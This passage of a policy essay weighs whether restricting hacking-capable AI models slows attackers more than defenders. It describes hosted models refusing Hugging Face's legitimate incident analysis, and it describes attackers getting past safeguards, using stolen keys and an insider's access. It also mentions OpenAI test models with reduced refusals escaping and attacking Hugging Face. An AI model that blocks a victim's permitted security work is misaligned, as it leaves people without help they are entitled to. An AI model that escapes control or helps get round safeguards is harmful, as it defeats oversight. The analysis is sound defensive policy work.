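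This market is only weak evidence that hackers value Claude. Many people who buy discounted access presumably want help with ordinary programming, or live in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. The largest abuse of accounts that Anthropic has measured was unrelated to hacking. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's Qwen models, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A hacking group has far fewer resources than Alibaba, but it needs only one working account.

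### Leaky bans and valuable access

Critics can reasonably conclude from these cases that bans on ordinary hosted models do a poor job of keeping attackers out. Attackers used other people's keys for weeks, and the models' safeguards seldom stopped the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos and OALABS examined. So q, the chance in the earlier arithmetic that an attacker gets unrestricted use of a restricted model, looks high for the Claude models in these reports, at least for persistent attackers who know where to find a key.

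Defenders of restrictions can answer that nobody steals what they can download for free. If DeepSeek's models were just as good, the ShinyHunters affiliates would have had no reason to take keys that might lead investigators to them. This is a fair point, but it depends on how much trouble the access really is. An attacker will choose the hosted model whenever

V(hosted) − V(open) > K(hosted) − K(open)

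where V is what a model is worth to the attacker and K is what it costs in money, effort and risk. If Claude is hard to get and the attacker uses it anyway, it must be considerably more useful than the alternative. If it is easy to get, the choice means much less.

A stolen key can make a closed model cheaper than an open-weight one. Claude Opus normally costs far more to run than DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it costs an attacker with a stolen key nothing, so even one who thought it only slightly better would use it. The affiliates found their keys while breaking into companies for other reasons and may have used them just because they were available. The editor of the OALABS report thinks a less restrictive model such as Kimi could probably have done everything in the report's logs. That is plausible, since the attacker was exploiting flaws that were already public, which is the kind of work open-weight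 models do best.

Convenience probably explains part of the preference too. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown researcher, told Forlini that open models can be similarly capable and less expensive but are potentially harder to set up. A crew that already programs with Claude Code has to do extra work to switch, and won't do it until forced to.

GTG-50020 is better evidence that attackers value the strongest models. This Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in search of a pre-release Claude model, despite already having a profitable business. In an earlier intrusion, the criminal had taken about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Turning from hotel-booking companies to AI vendors took time that could have gone into more extortion. The motive is uncertain, though, because access to an unreleased model could also have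 been sold for a lot.

Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different models. When an older Claude model and an open-weight one do the work about equally well, attackers use whichever is easier to get, and a ban delays them a little. At least one criminal thought access to the strongest models was worth a serious effort for work that no other models can do. Published accounts contain little about what most of these groups used after their bans, which would be the most direct evidence of how much the bans hindered them.

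### Fable, Mythos and the strictest controls

The attackers in these cases mostly used models that were behind the best available. The four groups CrowdStrike described almost always used older versions, and the models in the OALABS logs were at least a generation behind. Anthropic likewise says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos from December 2025 to August 2026, the period its September report covers.

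The obvious explanation is that the controls worked. GTG-50020 is the clearest comparison because the same criminal sought both ordinary and restricted access. The criminal got an AI vendor's working keys for several providers' models and immediately used them in further attacks, but every attempt to reach the pre-release model failed. The attacker's skill can't explain that difference, which suggests that the models' protection does. However, the thirty companies may have had no access to the pre-release model for the criminal to steal.

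Another explanation is that few attackers tried. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that the four groups used no new exploits and went after common, preventable weaknesses. They didn't need Mythos for that. He added that people with legitimate work use older models where they can to save money. Attackers also had little time to try, because Mythos Preview appeared only in April, about halfway through the period Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic did see several groups looking for ways into restricted models, but the number who tried may still have been small.

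Misuse could also have gone undetected, so the weight a finding of no misuse deserves depends on how good Anthropic is at detecting it. If five groups had used these models for hacking and Anthropic had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it would have missed all five only about 3% of the time. If the chance was 20%, it would have missed all five about a third of the time. Anthropic catches ordinary criminals fairly often on its other models, so the finding is decent evidence against widespread misuse by them. It is much weaker evidence about one careful state service that uses stolen credentials and makes only a few requests a day.

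Anthropic has already missed unauthorised use of a Mythos model at least once. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says a handful of people from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had used it regularly between then and 21 April, when Bloomberg published its story. They backed up their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor, which suggests it learned of the problem from journalists.

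Fortune (2026) reports that the group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. No one had to defeat the model's safeguards or invent a new attack on Anthropic. The case shows why RAND's scale puts insiders at OC3.

The users reportedly did nothing related to cybersecurity with the model, so the case is consistent with Anthropic's statement about malicious activity, but it contradicts the stronger claim that the controls kept unauthorised people out. A criminal in the same forum could have had the same access. Anthropic's own report describes another exception, the illicit distillation of a Fable or Mythos-class model. That wasn't hacking either, but Anthropic had forbidden it.

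At the time, these failures mattered more than a leaked Opus account would have. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI observed that only OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes offered hacking ability at the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, because no open-weight model had reached it. An attacker who wanted that ability had to get past the controls. GLM-5.3, released since then, comes close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so attackers have less reason to bypass the controls for that kind of work.

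Every approved organisation is also another place from which access can leak. If each one had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, a programme with 50 members would have a 39% chance of at least one leak in a year, and a programme with 500 would have a 99% chance. The 1% is hypothetical, but GTG-50020 chose thirty targets in four days, which suggests that attackers understand that more targets give them a better chance of getting in. By limiting access to approved organisations, a developer can keep a model from nearly all criminals for a while, but can't count on keeping it from all of them once hundreds of companies have access.

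## What a few months' delay is worth, and what it costs

While attackers wait for an open-weight model as good as a restricted one, some attacks don't happen or happen more slowly. Defenders can also use the time to fix flaws that the stronger model would have found, and those fixes remain useful after open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's withholding of Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of this benefit, because it combined the restriction with a programme for defenders and published some of the results.

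### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers, and it still lacked safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous answers. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Together they received up to $100 million in free use.

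Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

The published results are much better on what the model found than on what anyone fixed.

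| Date | Where | Found | Reported or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Partners' software | More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws | No total, but Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox |
| 22 May | Open-source projects | 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical | 530 high or critical flaws reported, 75 of them patched |
| End of July | Partners' software | At least 129,000 verified flaws | No total |
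| 2 November | Open-source projects | 37,966 suspected flaws | 5,087 reported, 629 of them patched |

The figure of 129,000, reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), is based on a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. Partners can repair their own code without asking anyone, so they have probably fixed a larger share than the open-source projects have. Most of the benefit of the delay would come from the partners' fixes, but outsiders can't check them.

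Open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. By then, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. By November, they had patched 12% of a much larger set of reported flaws, which also included less serious ones.

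VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower figure of 217 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, got this figure by counting the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared it with the 629 flaws on Anthropic's dashboard for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher number seems the better measure of what attackers can no longer use. It is still small next to the 37,966 findings, but outside firms had checked only 6,376 of those, and the rest may include many false alarms.

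VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was overstated. That may be true, but the count can't separate flaws that were never useful to attackers from flaws that defenders fixed in time. Attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws anyway, and a successful head start would also leave few of these exploited.

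### How much patching fits into the delay

A simple model with illustrative figures shows what a delay can achieve. Suppose that a patch for a flaw is available and that half of the remaining vulnerable systems install it every 60 days. After t days, the share still vulnerable is

(1/2)^(t/60)

This leaves 25% of systems unpatched after four months and about 9% after seven. Four to seven months is roughly the range of the open-weight lag that UK AISI measured in July. The unpatched share is much higher if some systems never install the patch, or if the patch isn't ready when the delay begins.

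| Days since the delay began | Patch ready on day 0 | Patch ready on day 0, but 20% never install it | Patch ready on day 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 120 | 25% | 40% | 59% |
| 210 | 9% | 27% | 21% |

The last column is closest to what happened with much of the open-source software. Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm it, report it and write a fix before users can install it. Software makers commonly have 90 days to release a patch before the finder publishes the details. The planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, which largely ended the delay for building exploits, was about 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. On the model's assumptions, 19% of systems would still have been vulnerable by then if the patch had been ready at the start, and 46% if it had taken 75 days.

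Reducing the number of vulnerable systems doesn't always reduce the number of break-ins. If 100,000 systems have a flaw, 25,000 are still unpatched after four months, which is far more than a criminal crew could attack. A crew that takes any victim may break in just as often as before, but to different organisations. Patching hinders a spy who needs one particular ministry more, because there is a 75% chance that the ministry has fixed the flaw by then.

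Systems that are never patched gain nothing from the delay and may end up worse off, because attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw, as the tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed. If a hospital device can't be updated, its maker's published fix in effect shows everyone a flaw that an attacker would have had to discover before Glasswing.

Withholding a model doesn't stop state services from using exploits they already hold, but defenders might stop them by finding and fixing the flaws. Suppose a service has ten exploits and Glasswing's partners happen to find and fix the flaws behind three of them. The service then has to replace those three, without Mythos during the delay. This would hinder some of the most skilled attackers, but only the services know how often it has happened. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may also have very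 good models it hasn't released (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). If so, the delay for Chinese state hackers was shorter than comparisons of public models suggest.

The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws. Suppose instead that defenders start with 1,000 known, unfixed flaws, fix half of those outstanding every 60 days, and find 20 new ones a day. The backlog then grows to about 1,550 after four months and levels off near 1,730. VulnCheck's figures show a similar buildup. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's ledger gained 11,813 findings, about 215 a day, but only 15 more entries were marked as fixed.

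The flaws in a growing backlog existed before anyone found them, so the backlog itself does not create a new danger. But defenders benefit only from the flaws they fix before attackers can find them. Finding more flaws also creates extra work for maintainers when the reports are poor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they did not describe security flaws. The maintainers confirmed six others as low severity and had not yet decided on the remaining nine.

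Anthropic seems to have expected more time than it got. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came close to that class in exploit development in less than three months, though it was one model from one company.

### The order of June 2026

By June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards against hacking, and was limiting the related Mythos 5 to approved organisations. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

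The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to the statement, the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised concerns about the safeguards.

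The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers and promised to publish the weights. Nolan, in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, accepts that the release and the American order were not strictly connected but argues that people should see them together, because the order could not apply to the Chinese model. The timing can make the restriction look futile, since a Chinese company supplied a powerful model immediately after Washington took one away.

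This is less convincing than the timing makes it look. Z.ai must have prepared its release before the order, and the weights came out on 16 June, not 13 June. GLM-5.2 was also a poor replacement for the models the order removed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places its hacking ability at about the level of the older Claude Opus 4.6, much as UK AISI did. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which predates both models in the order.

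There is some evidence on the other side. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. GLM-5.2 was therefore a good substitute for attackers who needed to find a fairly ordinary flaw, but not for those who needed a difficult browser exploit.

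However, the safeguards had always kept attackers with an ordinary Fable 5 account from using the model's full hacking ability. The order could hinder these attackers only if Fable 5 with its safeguards was more useful for hacking than the best substitute, which might be GLM-5.2 or another company's model. The order hindered almost no attackers if Anthropic was right about how little the trick achieved, but it may have hindered some if the government knew of a more serious way around the safeguards.

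The critics are therefore probably right that this particular order was futile, but that doesn't mean withholding Mythos Preview was. Anthropic had never offered that model to the public, and in June nobody could download anything close to it. The order was also brief. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, and the government kept the power to reimpose the controls.

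Eighteen days is too short for the ban to show much effect on attackers, but defenders noticed it immediately. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that it was hampering legitimate work.

### Jaya Baloo's case for defenders

A restriction that slows attackers can still do harm if it slows defenders more. Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief of Aisle, argued this in June in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* Her company sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it competes with Mythos, but she treats the opposing case fairly. She accepts that limiting access can slow the spread of a capability, raise costs and reduce the number of people who can quickly turn a new technique into a weapon.

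She objects that defenders need the same abilities, because they can't judge how serious a flaw is without understanding how someone would exploit it. Defenders are also short of time, staff and tools, and unlike attackers, they have to follow procurement rules. She expects small companies and public bodies to lose most, because a large bank can hire people to do what a model would have done. She thinks policymakers should ask whether the total benefit to defence exceeds the advantage to attackers, instead of whether a tool could help an attacker.

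That is the right comparison, but her main historical example only partly fits. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, and Baloo says this mostly delayed defenders. People could copy the software, so the government had no practical way to give it only to defenders. A developer can restrict a hosted model that way, at least for a while. The encryption example fits the June order much better, since that order cut off honest users because of their nationality.

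Her claim that defenders lose more than attackers also depends on how access is restricted. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for months while almost all attackers did not. For Mozilla, the restriction was an advantage. Baloo's argument applies to organisations outside the programme, which in June meant nearly all of them. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, Anthropic had reached about one in a thousand. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

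Organizations without access could still benefit indirectly. A small clinic that runs Firefox benefits from Mozilla's fixes without using Mythos. But it gets no help with its own badly configured network, and many skilled attackers get in through such misconfigurations.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Critics' favourite example of the burden on defenders is the intrusion at Hugging Face, which lasted from 9 to 13 July. The company wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant sending a model large amounts of real attack code, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the hosted models the company tried first blocked the requests. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the company's later technical report named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which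 "refused a large part of that work".

Hosted models refused to help a genuine victim during an incident. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. The refusals delayed the work, but Hugging Face has not said by how much.

Most victims would have had more difficulty than Hugging Face, an AI company with the hardware and staff to run a very large model at short notice. The programmer Simon Willison gives the size of GLM-5.2 as 1.51 terabytes. A town council that discovered an intruder would be unlikely to get the model running within a day, so it would have to rely on a hosted model or an outside firm.

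The case is weaker evidence about attackers. Hugging Face complained that its attacker was bound by no usage policy, which was true, but the attacker was a set of OpenAI's own test models that had escaped. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced their refusals to measure their full ability. The incident shows what a capable model can do without safeguards, and that safeguards can obstruct a victim. It doesn't show that criminals could have got the same help. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

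### Vetted access and the Five Eyes warning

Vetted access should reduce this burden, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the attack. The security company PromptArmor notes that Anthropic's programme did not cover Fable 5 at the time. Customers of Fable 5 also had to let Anthropic store and review their requests, which many organisations could not accept for data containing passwords and customer records.

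Anthropic has since widened access. In August it made Mythos 5 available through security companies and offered $35 million in credits, mainly to open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of vetted access. The Hacker News reports how Opus 5.5's safeguards responded to 50 attack tasks under two of these levels and under unvetted access.

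| Access | Tasks blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|
| No vetting | 50 |
| Defense Access, for incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised attacks on clients' systems | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards, so a vetted penetration tester loses nothing on this test. The 46 tasks blocked at the lower level were attack tasks, so they don't show that incident responders lose most of what they need. Anthropic hasn't published how often the safeguards block honest defensive work, which would be a more useful number. It says it expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked.

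Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, so the programme no longer serves only large organisations. But an organisation has to apply before it needs the help. A company that has never thought about AI is unlikely to have approval when it is attacked, and it may not have time to get its identity checked during the attack.

A warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave one reason to accept some of these drawbacks. On 22 June its leaders said that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, and called for a response from whole organisations and whole societies (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). If the warning was right, every month before skilled attackers had such models was valuable, particularly to organisations that were slow to patch.

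The warning also supports part of Baloo's argument. If organisations have only months to prepare, keeping the best tools from most of them wastes some of that time. But much of the most urgent work doesn't need a Mythos-class model. Turning on multi-factor authentication and installing existing patches would stop many intrusions, and neither requires AI. Companies using the publicly available Opus 4.7 also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had patched from Mythos Preview's reports by the same date.

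### Refusals, monitoring and staged release

The three main ways to restrict a model differ a good deal in how much they hinder skilled attackers relative to the trouble they cause defenders.

| Restriction | Likely effect on skilled attackers | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Broad refusals | Usually a short delay while they reword the request or change models | High, because honest security work often looks like an attack |
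| Account monitoring | Small for quick thefts, larger for campaigns that last weeks | Low for most, but serious for anyone handling confidential incident data |
| Staged release, with early access for defenders | Large for work that only the withheld model does well, until a substitute appears | Low for approved organisations, high for the rest |

Broad refusals have the worst balance of benefits and drawbacks. They blocked Hugging Face, which had no reason to disguise its work, but the hackers in the leaked logs mostly got past them. Refusals may hinder attackers more on the newest models. Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 attack tasks at the first request when the user wasn't vetted, but that doesn't show whether it would stop an expert who spent a week splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces.

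Narrower refusals would probably hinder defenders less. Guru and colleagues found that 84% of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned had sought help with evading defences. A company investigating a break-in rarely needs new malware that security products can't recognise, so refusing to write it would burden few defenders apart from penetration testers, who can apply for vetted access. But the company may need help reading and explaining malware that somebody else wrote, so a filter that blocks both kinds of request will mostly obstruct victims.

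Monitoring hinders defenders least because it lets them work until something looks wrong. It also makes narrower refusals possible. Guru and colleagues used what they learned from the banned accounts to improve the filters and to decide which kinds of request should require vetting. But monitoring may be too slow to stop a theft, which can be over within hours. The data it requires can also drive away customers who are dealing with an intrusion.

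Staged release is the only one of the three that clearly kept a major new ability from most skilled attackers, and the only one that can leave defenders better off than an immediate public release would. Its value depends on how much more capable the withheld model is than the publicly available ones. In CAISI's tests, the publicly released GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 65.6%, but scored only 40.7% on ExploitBench, compared with Mythos Preview's 57.2%. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept very little puzzle-solving ability from attackers, but considerably more ability to build exploits. CAISI ran the tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the real difference was larger than the gap in scores.

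As open-weight models improve during the delay, the restriction also hinders attackers less, while defenders still waiting for approval lose as much as before. Once GLM-5.3 was available, keeping Mythos Preview from an honest security team did little to stop a well-equipped criminal from building exploits. For a staged release to do more good than harm, the developer therefore has to admit defenders faster than open-weight models catch up, and do so again for each new frontier model.
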